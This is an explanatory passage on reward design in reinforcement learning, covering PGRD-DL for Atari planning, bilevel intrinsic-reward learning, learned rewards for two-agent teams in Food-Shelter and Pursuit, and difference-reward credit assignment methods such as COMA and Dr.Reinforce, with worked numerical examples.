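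PGRD could learn how much each Othello square was worth, but the researchers had to decide that squares were the right features. An Atari game gives the agent only a screen of pixels. Guo and colleagues therefore replaced the weighted features with a convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images, and called the method PGRD-DL. The guidance reward is

R(s, a) = change in game score + network bonus for action a in state s

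The network takes the last four screens as input and outputs one bonus for each action. UCT plans with R in the usual way and keeps its own exploration term, separate from the bonus. While the network is learning, the agent chooses its real moves through the softmax rule.

As in the original PGRD, the agent needs to know how a change in the reward would have changed the probability of the action it took. Because UCT's score for an action is an average over simulated paths, the effect of any single reward is easy to calculate. Suppose the agent takes action a, and n(b) of its simulated paths begin with action b. Adding a small amount of reward at depth h on one of those paths changes the logarithm of a's probability at the rate

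([a = b] − μ(b)) × γ^h / n(b)

where [a = b] is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise, and μ(b) is the probability of choosing b.

For example, suppose 80 simulated paths begin with action A and 20 with action B, and the agent takes A, which had a probability of 0.6. With γ at 0.99, the rate for a reward at depth 10 is 0.4 × 0.904 / 80, or about 0.0045, on one of the A paths and −0.4 × 0.904 / 20, or about −0.018, on one of the B paths. Each B path has more influence because it is averaged with fewer others. If A then turns out well, the update raises the bonuses along the A paths and lowers those along the B paths.

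Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a neural network, turns these rates into changes in the network's weights. PGRD-DL adds up the contributions of every reward on every path. It treats the paths as fixed, although changing the bonuses would also change which paths UCT tries.

The original PGRD update was so noisy that the network's weights diverged. Guo and colleagues reduced the noise by subtracting the running average of the objective reward from each new reward, so that an action gets credit only for doing better than usual. They also accumulated the gradient over a whole episode before updating the weights.

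### Results on 25 games

The researchers trained a network for each of 25 games, for up to 5,000 games of play or a million steps. They left out games such as Pong, in which UCT already got the highest possible score. They then fixed the network and averaged the scores of 20 further games. UCT ran 100 simulations per decision, each to a depth of 100 frames. The agent chose an action every fourth frame, so it looked 25 actions ahead.

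The bonus significantly improved UCT's score in 18 of the 25 games, but evaluating the network raised the time per decision from 200 to 300 milliseconds. For a fairer comparison, Guo and colleagues gave plain UCT the extra time, either to search to 200 frames or to run 200 simulations. The learned bonus beat the better of these two in 15 of the 18 games.

| Game | Plain UCT | UCT with learned bonus | Plain UCT, deeper | Plain UCT, more simulations |
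|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGunner | 21,050 | 826,785 | 33,000 | 22,755 |
| Q*Bert | 2,706 | 47,599 | 6,444 | 4,456 |
| Breakout | 48 | 746 | 516 | 79 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 60,353 | 99,728 | 77,211 |
| UpNDown | 127,515 | 103,351 | 109,083 | 144,410 |

In StarGunner, the bonus multiplied the score by 39, while doubling the search depth raised it by just over 50%. In Asterix, the bonus helped considerably, but deeper search helped more. In UpNDown, the average score was lower with the bonus and highest with more simulations, although scores varied widely from game to game.

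Q*Bert shows what the network can add. The player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off the edge, but the fall takes many steps, during which the score doesn't change. In a position where a move to the left would be fatal, the network gave that move a negative bonus and the other moves positive ones. UCT could then avoid the edge without having to simulate the whole fall. (The researchers had chosen the learning rate by its results on Q*Bert and Ms. Pac-Man, which may have favoured those two games.)

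The equal-time comparison for the Atari games leaves out training time. At 300 milliseconds each, a million training decisions would take about three and a half days for a single game. The Othello agents did their learning within the measured time per decision. The Atari method saves time overall only if the designer uses the trained network long enough to make up for the time spent training it.

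### What the emulator supplies

Guo and colleagues used the game emulator, a program that reproduces the original console, as UCT's model. The emulator can copy the exact state of the game, including anything the screen does not show, and restore the copy as often as the search requires. At each decision, UCT restored the current state 100 times and played up to 100 frames each time. It therefore simulated up to 10,000 frames to choose each action, which lasted four frames.

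The emulator also pauses while the agent plans. Four frames last about 67 milliseconds on the original console, but the agent needed 300 milliseconds to choose an action. A robot can't return the world to an earlier state or pause it while planning. To use PGRD-DL without an emulator, an agent would need a learned model that stays accurate for 25 actions. Later systems run tree search inside learned models of this kind.

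The finished bonus does not remove the need for the emulator either, because it improves UCT's search but does not replace it.

### Learning rewards without a planner

The Othello and Atari experiments date from 2012 and 2016. Researchers later extended the optimal reward problem to agents that learn a policy directly and so don't need a simulator to choose actions.

PGRD relies on a fixed planner, which turns any reward into behaviour by a known formula. In a learning agent, the reward affects behaviour only by changing what the agent learns. The reward's gradient therefore has to pass through the learning process, which creates a two-level problem. At the lower level, the agent improves its policy using the guidance reward. At the upper level, the guidance reward changes so that the improved policy earns more objective reward.

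Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, worked this out for agents that learn by policy gradient. Let w stand for the weights of the policy and θ for the weights of a learned bonus. After taking action a, the agent updates its policy:

w′ = w + α × (G + λB) × ∇μ(a)/μ(a)

G is the discounted objective reward that followed the action, B is the discounted bonus, and λ sets how much the bonus counts. Only B depends on θ, so it is possible to calculate how a change in θ would have changed w′. The chain rule then gives the effect on the expected objective return J:

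∂J/∂θ = ∂J/∂w′ × ∂w′/∂θ

Suppose an agent has two actions and a single policy weight w, and takes the second action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Only the second action earns an objective reward, which is 1, and the bonus θ applies only to that action. Both w and θ start at 0, and α and λ are 1. The agent takes the second action, for which ∇μ/μ is 0.5, so w′ is 0.5 × (1 + θ), or 0.5. This raises the probability of the second action to about 0.62. Increasing θ would raise w′ at a rate of 0.5, and increasing w′ would raise the expected objective reward at a rate of about 0.235. The gradient with respect to θ is the product of these rates, about 0.12, so the agent increases the bonus.

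Measuring ∂J/∂w′ directly would require a new episode with the updated policy. Zheng and colleagues instead reused the old episode and corrected for the difference between the two policies' action probabilities, so their method needs no resets or additional experience.

They added the learned bonus to a standard learning agent on 15 Atari games. The bonus raised the score in all 15, and by more than ten per cent in nine. However, they tried 24 combinations of settings for the bonus and reported the best results, while the agent without a bonus kept its default settings. In five simulated robot tasks, they used the same settings throughout and delivered the objective reward only every 20 steps. The bonus helped in four tasks and worsened performance in the fifth, which involved a four-legged robot called Ant.

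### Weaknesses of the two-level gradient

This method evaluates a reward by its effect on the next policy update, but a reward that helps now may lead to a poor policy later. Following the gradient through many updates would account for more of these later effects, but the computer would have to store every intermediate step. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) avoids this storage by using only the policy at the end of learning.

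When the agent has finished learning, its average policy update is zero. If the reward then changes slightly, the policy changes until the update is zero again. Suppose that, for small changes, the update rises by 0.2 per unit increase in the reward and falls by 0.5 per unit increase in the policy weight. The weight will then settle 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, units higher per unit increase in the reward. With many weights, the division becomes multiplication by a matrix inverse, which the researchers approximated.

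They used the method to decide how far to trust a designer's hints. The guidance reward was a learned mixture of the objective reward, the designer's hint and a correction. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps, they tested a hint that rewarded the actions of a bad policy. An agent that added this hint to the objective reward scored about 9, while one that used the learned mixture scored about 476. With a good hint, addition scored 499 and the learned mixture 487, so protecting against bad hints lowered the score only slightly.

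The calculation assumes that the agent's learning converges and that the matrix has an inverse. The problem may also be ambiguous. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that several policies may be optimal for the same guidance reward but earn different amounts of objective reward. The guidance reward's score then depends on which policy the agent learns.

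As with PGRD, sparse rewards are a problem, because the upper level learns nothing until the agent earns some objective reward. Rati Devidze's thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, addresses this by combining a learned reward with a bonus for states the agent has rarely visited. It also simplifies the gradient so that an action's learned reward rises, relative to the alternatives, if the action led to more objective reward than the agent usually gets from that state. This update needs only records of what the agent did, so it also works for Q-learning and other agents that do not use policy gradients.

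The thesis includes a theorem about a simplified learner on a chain of states, with the goal n steps to the right of the start and a dead end m steps to the left. With the objective reward alone, the expected learning time is at least 2^(n−1) steps, and adding only the learned reward does not improve this bound. With the visit bonus alone, learning takes n(n + m + 2) steps, and with both the visit bonus and the learned reward, it takes at most n + m + 2. For n = 20 and m = 40, these figures are at least 524,288, 1,240 and at most 62 steps, respectively.

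In one experiment, the agent had to find the right key before going to a goal, but could earn a small reward at the goal without it. Three methods that learned a reward without a visit bonus did worse than the objective reward alone, because they reinforced the habit of collecting the small reward. The combined method did best. However, all the experiments used small navigation tasks, and the thesis leaves open whether the combined method is stable.

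Two-level methods are still limited mainly by the amount of computation they need, according to a review by Bahrpeyma (2026), *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Performance also varies by chance from one training run to the next, which makes it hard to tell whether a change in the reward helped. Bahrpeyma compared 21 methods that add a changing bonus to the task's reward, and none both chose the bonus by measured performance and guaranteed that the optimal policy would stay the same. A method could do both, for example by learning only potentials, but Sorg and colleagues found in their mazes that this restriction makes an agent that plans with UCT perform worse.

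## Two agents with one goal and different rewards

A planner in a team cannot be sure what its teammates will do, a limit that a lone planner does not have. Liu and colleagues tested whether learned guidance rewards could make up for this limit as well as for shallow planning. They gave two agents the same objective reward and let each learn its own guidance reward.

### The team optimal reward problem

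For a team of n agents, the designer looks for a set of guidance rewards, one for each agent:

(R¹\*, …, Rⁿ\*) = arg max of E[U(h)], where h comes from running all n agents together in M, each with its own reward

U(h) is the average objective reward per step, and it is the same for the whole team.

The rewards have to suit each other as well as the agents and the environment. Suppose a team needs one agent to fetch food and another to repair a shelter. If one agent's reward leads it to fetch food, the best reward for its teammate is one that leads it to repair the shelter. Swapping the two rewards works equally well, so there are two good solutions. Agents that cannot communicate have to settle on the same one through experience. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. With 100 candidate rewards per agent, there are 10,000 combinations for two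 agents and ten billion for five.

Liu and colleagues instead had each agent plan with UCT while adjusting its own reward with PGRD, the gradient method from the foraging experiments. When one agent's reward changes, its behaviour changes, so the other agent faces a different task.

### Food-Shelter and Pursuit

The two test worlds come from an earlier paper by Liu, Singh and colleagues, *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams* (2012). Food-Shelter is a grid of seven rows and five columns, with a shelter in the middle of the bottom row. Walls divide the upper part into five corridors. Food lies at the top of one corridor, and when an agent gathers it, the team earns a reward of 1 and more food appears in a different corridor. At every step, the shelter has a 0.3 chance of breaking. The team then loses 1 per step until an agent goes there and repairs it.

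The nearest food is six squares from the shelter, so fetching it and returning takes at least 13 steps. If nobody stays behind, the shelter is broken for about ten of those steps on average. The team then loses about ten times what the food is worth, so one agent needs to stay near the shelter.

In Pursuit, two agents hunt a prey on a five-by-five grid. The prey moves after seeing where the agents have gone, and keeps as far from them as it can. Both agents are needed to catch it by pinning it in a corner, and their roles are much the same. The team earns a reward of 1 for each capture, and then the agents and the prey return to their starting corners.

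The agents could see the whole grid and had an exact model of it. To predict its teammate, each agent counted how often the teammate had taken each action in similar situations. During a search, UCT drew the teammate's simulated actions from these frequencies.

Each agent's guidance reward had a single adjustable weight, θ:

R = objective reward + θ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent was last on the square it now occupies. If the agent stays where it is, c is 1 and the second term is zero. If it enters a square it left 20 steps ago, the term is 0.95θ. A positive weight therefore encourages the agent to visit squares it has not been on recently, and a negative weight discourages this. Both weights started at zero, so the agents began with the objective reward.

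Liu and colleagues compared three teams. In the first, both agents kept the objective reward. In the second, each agent learned its own weight. In the third, the agents shared one weight, which they updated with the average of their two gradients. The researchers tried planning depths from 2 to 8 with 50 to 500 simulations per decision, and averaged 100 trials for each setting. A trial lasted 5,000 steps in Food-Shelter and 10,000 in Pursuit.

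In Food-Shelter, separate weights gave the best results, a common weight did slightly worse, and the objective reward did far worse. In Pursuit, the common weight did best, followed by separate weights and then the objective reward. A common weight suits Pursuit because the agents don't need to differ, and they can combine their experience to estimate one number instead of two.

In both worlds, the learned rewards performed better at every limit on computing time per decision, so the team version also achieved strong mitigation. For single agents with exact models, Bratman and colleagues had found that the advantage disappeared once the agents had enough time to plan. The unknown teammate may explain the difference, because more computing time lets an agent search further but does not correct a wrong prediction of what the other agent will do.

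### How the agents divided the work

In most Food-Shelter trials, one agent learned a slightly positive weight and the other a slightly negative one. The agent with the positive weight became the forager. The food moves, so an agent that seeks out squares it has not visited recently is more likely to find it. The agent with the negative weight tended to stay at the shelter and became the repairer. In Pursuit, both agents usually learned similar positive weights.

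The weights in Food-Shelter were all within about 0.12 of zero, while food was worth 1. Small weights can still matter because a planner often finds no food within reach, and many actions then look equally good. A weight of 0.05 adds 0.0475 to the reward for entering a square last visited 20 steps ago, which is enough to break a tie, while a weight of −0.05 subtracts the same amount and makes staying put look better.

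Under the PGRD update, one shared reward can push two agents' weights in opposite directions. In a simplified example that ignores the later steps of each plan, the forager has just entered a square where the visit feature is 0.95, when the average over its possible actions was 0.6. The repairer has stayed at the shelter, where the feature is 0, when its average was 0.5. If the team earns 1 for food, the forager's weight rises in proportion to 0.95 − 0.6, or 0.35, and the repairer's falls in proportion to 0.5. With the step size and temperature that Liu and colleagues used, the changes are 0.0035 and −0.005. Small chance differences in the agents' early actions can therefore grow into separate roles.

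The researchers measured specialisation by calculating food gathering as a share of each agent's gathering and repair jobs, then taking the difference between the two agents' shares. If gathering makes up 90% of one agent's jobs and 20% of the other's, the score is 0.7. A score of 1 means that one agent did all the gathering and the other did all the repairs. At most settings, agents with separate learned rewards scored well above agents with the objective reward.

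At the greatest planning depth, this advantage vanished, and agents with the objective reward specialised as much or more. An eight-step plan from the shelter can reach the food in any of the three central corridors, so an agent can tell from the objective reward alone that the trip is worthwhile. Liu and colleagues concluded that the agents no longer had planning limits for a learned reward to overcome. However, the agents still had to guess each other's actions, and their learned weights still differed clearly at that depth.

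The researchers also gave the agents a "stay" action, which is useful to a repairer and almost useless to a forager. The extra action made planning harder for both agents by raising the number of possible five-step sequences from 1,024 to 3,125. Average returns fell in every team tested, but less in teams with separate learned rewards. The two weights also moved further apart. At one planning setting, the forager with the objective reward stayed put 1,113 times in a trial, while the forager with a learned reward did so 185 times. At another setting, the figures were 683 and 140.

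### Which tasks need different behaviour

*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) studies more generally when a team gains from dividing its work. In its setup, each agent splits one unit of effort among several tasks. One formula turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and another combines the scores into the team's reward.

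Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks. Each task's score is the larger of the two agents' efforts, and the team earns the lower of the two scores. If the agents have to behave identically, the team can earn at most 0.5, by having both agents split their effort evenly. If each agent takes a different task, the team earns 1. Now suppose each task's score is the smaller of the two efforts, so that a task needs both agents. Dividing the tasks between them then doesn't help. Food-Shelter resembles the first case, since one agent is enough to gather food or repair the shelter, and Pursuit resembles the second.

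The result is about behaviour, and agents can sometimes behave differently with the same reward. Amir and colleagues also found that agents with identical neural networks could take on different roles once they observed enough about each other. This may help explain why a common learned weight did nearly as well as separate weights in Food-Shelter, where both agents could see the whole grid. With the same reward, an agent near the food can go up a corridor while an agent near the shelter goes back to repair it.

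Language-model agents have also divided work without separately designed rewards. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained teams of up to nine agents on a single collective reward, and the teams learned to divide their work without any estimate of individual contributions. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), seven agents without role labels played Cleanup, a game with an orchard and a river that needs cleaning. Three picked about 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned the river and picked none, and one barely moved. But when the same method trained two agents for a cooking game, one did most of the work while the other spent about 72% of its time waiting.

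### Predicting the teammate

An exact simulator of Food-Shelter returns the result of any pair of actions, but each agent has to supply its teammate's action as well as its own. *Decentralized MCTS via Learned Teammate Models* (Czechowski and Oliehoek, 2020) describes two ways to do this. An agent can search over every combination of actions, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. With four moves each, two agents have more than a million five-step combinations, compared with 1,024 sequences for one agent. The agent can instead predict its teammate's actions and search only over its own, as Liu and colleagues did, which takes less computation.

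Liu and colleagues tested seven models for predicting the teammate's actions. All of them counted past actions, but they differed in how finely they divided the counts by situation. The least detailed model kept one set of counts for the whole trial. The most detailed kept a separate set for every combination of the agent's own location, its teammate's location and the location of the food or prey. The table shows how many sets of counts each model could need, given the sizes of the two grids.

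| Information used to predict the teammate | Food-Shelter | Pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Teammate's location | 35 | 25 |
| Food or prey location | 5 | 25 |
| Teammate's and food or prey locations | 175 | 625 |
| Own location | 35 | 25 |
| Own and food or prey locations | 175 | 625 |
| All three locations | 6,125 | 15,625 |

In Food-Shelter, the agents did best when they used only the teammate's location. All three models that used the agent's own location did worse than the model with no information. This makes sense for the most detailed model, which had up to 6,125 sets of counts to fill in a trial of only 5,000 steps. But the model that used only the agent's own location had no more sets to fill than the best model. Liu and colleagues suggested that the forager moves around so much that its own location makes its teammate harder to learn about.

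Another possibility is that the planner mistakes a coincidence for a cause. Suppose the repairer happened to repair the shelter several times while the forager was in the left-hand corridor. If the forager's model uses the forager's location, it may predict a repair whenever the forager enters that corridor. The forager could then choose its route to try to influence its teammate. The experiments did not test either explanation.

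More information helped in Pursuit, and the most detailed model did best, even though it could need more sets of counts than there were steps in a trial. To trap the prey, each agent has to respond to the positions of both the prey and the other agent, so a model that leaves out either position lacks much of what determines the teammate's next move. Returning the agents to the same starting corners after every capture probably helped too, because it put them back in familiar situations.

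Learned rewards beat the objective reward under all seven teammate models in both worlds (the Pursuit comparison used the common weight). The models also affected which rewards the agents learned. When the Food-Shelter agents used only the teammate's location, one average weight was positive and the other negative. With the most detailed model, both averages were negative, so neither agent had a bonus for exploring. A poor model of the teammate therefore harmed both the search and the reward that guided it. In each world, the main results used the best model, which the researchers picked after trying all seven.

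Counting actions is practical only in small worlds. Czechowski and Oliehoek instead trained neural networks to predict the actions of robots cleaning a factory floor. In a test with two robots and eight pieces of litter, each robot initially assumed that the other would clean the larger piles, so both went for the smaller ones. They cleaned about 5.5 pieces on average. After one robot had learned the other's actual behaviour from 320 simulated runs, the average rose to about 7.9.

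Even these robots planned with more than the team's reward. During the search, each robot also received a bonus of 0.7 for cleaning a piece itself, to stop it from leaving the work to others. The researchers set this guidance reward by hand and used the same one for every robot.

### Learning at the same time

Predictions become harder when all the agents keep changing. Suppose each Food-Shelter agent expects the other to stay at the shelter. Both then go out for food, and the shelter breaks. If each then learns that the other goes out, both return to the shelter and nobody gathers food. They could keep switching like this forever.

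Czechowski and Oliehoek avoided such loops by letting only one agent update its predictions at a time. They proved that, with perfect predictions and enough simulations, the team's return never falls from one update to the next. This holds even though the other agents' predictions of the updated agent are then out of date, because that agent changes only in ways that work at least as well with what the others actually do. The process ends at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve the team's return by changing its own behaviour alone, but this may be far from the best the team could do. In tests where litter appeared at random, further updates sometimes made the robots perform worse, which the researchers attributed to imperfect learning.

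This proof does not apply to Liu and colleagues' agents, which changed their predictions and rewards at the same time throughout each trial. The evidence that they learned stably comes from the Food-Shelter trials. Over 100 trials at one setting, the specialisation score settled close to 1 more often with separate learned rewards than with the objective reward. The learned rewards thus made the agents more likely to settle into fixed roles, but did not guarantee it.

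Later work partly explains why changing the rewards slowly might help. In *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), each agent learns how much weight to give to several extra rewards, such as rewards for approaching different landmarks. The agents learn these weights from the team's reward plus a bonus for choosing different weights from one another. Once the weights are set, the agents have different rewards, and their behaviour may settle at a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium moves as the weights change.

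Wang and colleagues proved that the agents can follow the equilibrium if it moves slowly enough. Suppose each update multiplies the agents' distance from the equilibrium by ρ, which is less than 1, and each change of size δ in the weights moves the equilibrium by at most Cδ. In the long run, the distance is at most Cδ/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, C = 1 and δ = 0.01, it is at most 0.1. But the proof assumes that the agents start near an equilibrium that attracts them, so it does not show that they will find one or that it will be good for the team. The proof is also for agents that learn a policy by gradient ascent, rather than agents that plan with UCT.

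In one experiment, two agents had to cover two landmarks. They learned to prefer different landmarks and succeeded every time. The best of three standard methods, which gave both agents equal weights on the extra rewards, succeeded 80% of the time. A moderate bonus for having different weights sped up early learning, but a large one slowed it down. The researchers averaged only three training runs for each method.

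A stronger guarantee is possible if the agents do not interfere with each other. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) studies a leader who pays each agent a bonus for certain actions and wants to balance the result against the cost. The paper proves that its algorithm converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer bring any improvement, but it assumes that no agent's actions affect another agent's state. Food-Shelter breaks this assumption whenever one agent takes the food that the other was heading for.

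### Larger teams

Liu and colleagues tested only two agents, on grids of 35 and 25 squares, and did not prove that learning converges when agents learn at the same time. The agents could see everything, had exact models of the grid and learned one weight each. Liu and colleagues expected the reward learning to extend to larger teams because the agents learn their weights in parallel and each agent's share of that computation does not grow with the team.

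Grunitzki, da Silva and Bazzan, in *A Flexible Approach for Designing Optimal Reward Functions* (2017), argued that optimising a separate reward for each agent might not scale, and searched for one reward function that every agent could use. They tested it on two agents that had to carry an object home together, a task that takes at least 12 steps. With the best reward they selected, the agents took 12.4 steps on average, compared with 17.8 for a reward designed by hand. The agents used Q-learning and did not need a model of the world. But the search evaluated 1,000 candidate rewards, while the agents of Liu and colleagues adjusted theirs within a single trial. Grunitzki and colleagues did not test a larger team, so their experiment does not show whether a shared reward scales better.

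Giving agents a common reward also removes the specialisation that helped in Food-Shelter, and some larger groups do better when their members have narrower goals than the group's. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022), a population of agents received over 30% more reward when its members partly pursued personal or subgroup goals than when they all pursued only the population's goal.

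Noise in the shared objective reward may be a greater obstacle than computing time. In a team of ten, that reward depends mostly on the other nine agents, so each agent needs more experience to learn whether its weight helped, unless it receives a signal that isolates its contribution.

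## Rewarding each agent for the difference it makes

One way to isolate an agent's contribution is to compare the team's score with the score the team would have had if that agent had done something else. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, worked out when such a comparison makes a good reward. They studied how to reward each agent in a large group of learning agents, without central control, so that the group raises a shared score.

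### Two tests for an individual reward

Wolpert and Tumer judge an agent's reward by whether it is aligned and whether it is learnable. An aligned reward (they call it "factored") always moves in the same direction as the team's score when the agent changes its action and everything else stays the same.

A learnable reward responds mostly to the agent's own actions:

learnability = average change in the reward when this agent acts differently / average change in the reward when the other agents act differently

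The top of the fraction is the signal the agent is trying to detect, and the bottom is noise from its teammates.

Using the team's score as each agent's reward guarantees alignment, but in a large team that reward is hard to learn from. A reward that depends only on the agent's own action has no noise from other agents, but it may be misaligned. In general, no reward is both perfectly aligned and free of this noise. For example, suppose the score is x × y, where one agent controls x and another controls y. Increasing x raises the score if y is positive and lowers it if y is negative, so no reward based on x alone can be aligned in both cases.

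### The difference reward

The difference reward is the team's score minus the score with this agent's action replaced by a default action c, such as doing nothing:

D(a) = G(a, others) − G(c, others)

Here G is the team's score, a is the agent's action and "others" stands for what its teammates did. To see that D is aligned, compare any two actions a and b:

D(a) − D(b) = [G(a, others) − G(c, others)] − [G(b, others) − G(c, others)] = G(a, others) − G(b, others)

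The subtracted score does not depend on the agent's action, so switching actions changes the difference reward by exactly as much as it changes the team's score. This holds for any default action, although the choice of default can affect how easily the agent learns.

Suppose site A is worth 10 and site B is worth 6, and a site's value counts toward the score if at least one agent covers it. Two agents are both at A, so the score is 10. Removing either agent would leave the score at 10, so each has a difference reward of 0. If one of them moves to B, the score rises to 16. Without that agent it would be 10, so its difference reward is 6.

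The table compares three rewards for the agent deciding whether to move. It gives learnability for the case where the agent has moved to B and its teammate is at A.

| Reward | Stay at A | Move to B | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's score | 10 | 16 | 0.6 |
| Value of the agent's own site | 10 | 6 | Unlimited |
| Difference reward | 0 | 6 | 1 |

An agent rewarded with the value of its own site would stay at A, where it contributes nothing. Moving would raise both the team's score and the agent's difference reward, but the difference reward varies less with what the teammate does. This gap widens in larger teams. If 50 more agents worked at other sites, their choices would change the team's score but not this agent's difference reward.

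Wolpert and Tumer tested this with 168 agents, each of which picked one of seven nights a week to visit a bar. A night with x visitors added x × e^(−x/6) to the team's score, which is highest with six visitors. They compared rewarding each agent with the team's score, with the difference reward (using staying at home as the default) and with an equal share of the night's score. A seventh visitor lowers the night's score from about 2.21 to 2.18 and so gets a difference reward of −0.03, but an equal share would still give that visitor 0.31.

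With equal shares, the group's results got worse as the agents learned, because they crowded into the same nights. The other two rewards both led to the best possible attendance, but at very different speeds. When only one night counted towards the score, agents that received the team's score took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as those with the difference reward. When all seven nights counted, they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. (These figures are averages of 50 runs.)

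### Computing what did not happen

In the bar problem, an agent can calculate its difference reward without a simulator from the attendance on the night it chose, because the scoring formula is known and each week is scored separately.

Over many steps, an action also changes later states and what teammates do in them. If the subtracted score still includes any of these effects, it depends on the action and the proof fails. In another of Wolpert and Tumer's experiments, each leader had two followers who always went to the bar on the same night as the leader. Suppose the score is 1 if all three go on night 1 and 0 if all three go on night 0. The formula also gives a score, say 3, for the leader going on night 0 and the followers on night 1, even though this never happens.

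If the designer replaces only the leader's choice with night 0, the leader gets 1 − 3, or −2, for choosing night 1 and 0 for choosing night 0, so it learns the wrong choice. Replacing the followers' choices as well gives the correct rewards, 1 and 0. Resetting everything the action affects requires a record of what happened and the scoring formula, but no model of how the world works. The designer does have to know what the action affects. Wolpert and Tumer had a program estimate this from correlations in past attendance, and the group's score soon rose to its maximum.

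If a simulator can replay the episode, the designer doesn't have to guess what would have happened under the default action. The designer restores the state just before the agent acted, replaces the action with the default and runs the episode again, letting the teammates react. The difference reward for the action is the original total minus the new one.

Both runs should use the same random events, or chance will hide the agent's effect. Moghaddasi (2026) measured this in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* by replaying single steps of simulated fires. Using different random events in the two runs made the variance of the difference reward 934 times larger. About 47% of the estimates were then negative, although firefighting can never increase burning in this simulator.

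Replay also takes a lot of computation. A 100-step episode with eight agents has 800 actions to replace. Simulating the rest of the episode after each replacement would take about 40,000 steps, compared with 100 for the episode itself.

### COMA: a learned critic as the baseline

In 2017, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced the extra simulations with a neural network. Their method, COMA, trains a critic, in the usual sense of a network that estimates value. The critic's estimate Q(a, others) is the return the team can expect from the current state if this agent takes action a and its teammates act as they did. The agent's credit for a is

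credit(a) = Q(a, others) − Σ μ(b) × Q(b, others)

where μ(b) is the agent's probability of choosing b. The sum is a counterfactual baseline, the return the team would expect if this agent drew its action afresh and its teammates' actions stayed the same. It takes the place of the default action, which can be hard to choose. In the two-site example, take an agent that picks A or B with equal probability while its teammate is at A. With an accurate critic, the baseline is (10 + 16)/2, or 13, so B earns a credit of 3 and A a credit of −3.

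Subtracting a baseline does not bias learning by policy gradient, provided that the baseline β does not depend on the action the agent took. Its average contribution to the gradient is

Σ μ(a) × β × ∇μ(a)/μ(a) = β × ∇Σ μ(a) = β × ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A good baseline leaves the average update the same and makes individual updates less noisy.

The critic takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs one estimate for each of the agent's own actions. With five agents and ten actions each, it needs ten outputs instead of one for each of the 100,000 possible combinations of actions. The agents use the critic only during training and afterwards act on what they can observe themselves.

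Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft. They could not reset the game to a chosen state. Each unit was a separate agent that could see only as far as it could shoot, and the game controlled an equal enemy force. They trained each method 35 times, and the table gives the percentage of battles won at the end of training.

| Battle | Hand-written rule | Independent critics (better of two versions) | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
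|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 39 | 47 |

The critic had information about the whole battle with both the ordinary and the counterfactual baseline, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the counterfactual, which added between 4 and 10 percentage points. Most of the improvement over independent critics came from using a central critic. In the mixed battle, a simple hand-written rule still did better than COMA.

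### Dr.Reinforce: a learned reward model

COMA's critic has a hard job. It has to predict all future reward, which changes whenever any agent's policy changes, and it learns partly from its own earlier estimates. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, proposed comparing immediate rewards instead. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, uses the exact reward function if the designer knows it. A variant, Dr.ReinforceR, trains a network to predict the team's immediate reward from the state and everyone's actions. At each step the agent's credit is

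r − Σ μ(b) × R̂(b, others)

where r is the reward the team actually received and R̂ is the network's prediction. The agent then learns from the discounted sum of these credits.

Estimation errors do less damage in Dr.ReinforceR than in COMA. Suppose both methods' networks wrongly estimate 17 instead of 10 for two agents at A, and correctly estimate 16 for one at each site. If one agent is at A and the other chooses between A and B with equal probability, the second agent's baseline is 16.5. COMA also uses the critic's estimate for the chosen action, so A gets a credit of 0.5 and B gets −0.5, even though B has the higher real reward. Dr.ReinforceR uses the real reward for the chosen action, so A gets 10 − 16.5, or −6.5, and B gets −0.5. The baseline is still wrong, but B's credit is higher than A's by 6, which is the real difference in reward.

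Castellini and colleagues compared the methods on ten-by-ten grids, with ten training runs for each team size. In one task, a team of rovers had to spread out over an equal number of landmarks without colliding. With three rovers, COMA and Dr.ReinforceR both learned good policies. With larger teams, both did worse than Dr.Reinforce with the exact reward, but Dr.ReinforceR did better than COMA. In the other task, predators had to stay within one square of a randomly moving prey. Dr.ReinforceR did nearly as well as Dr.Reinforce with the exact reward, while COMA with five or eight predators did worse than agents that learned independently from the team's reward. The researchers had tuned the learning rates with only three agents, which may have hurt some methods more than others in larger teams.

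Errors in the learned models partly explain these results. In the rover task, the reward network became less accurate as the team grew, especially for combinations of states and actions that the agents rarely visited. A counterfactual baseline relies on those predictions because it includes rewards for actions that the agent did not take.

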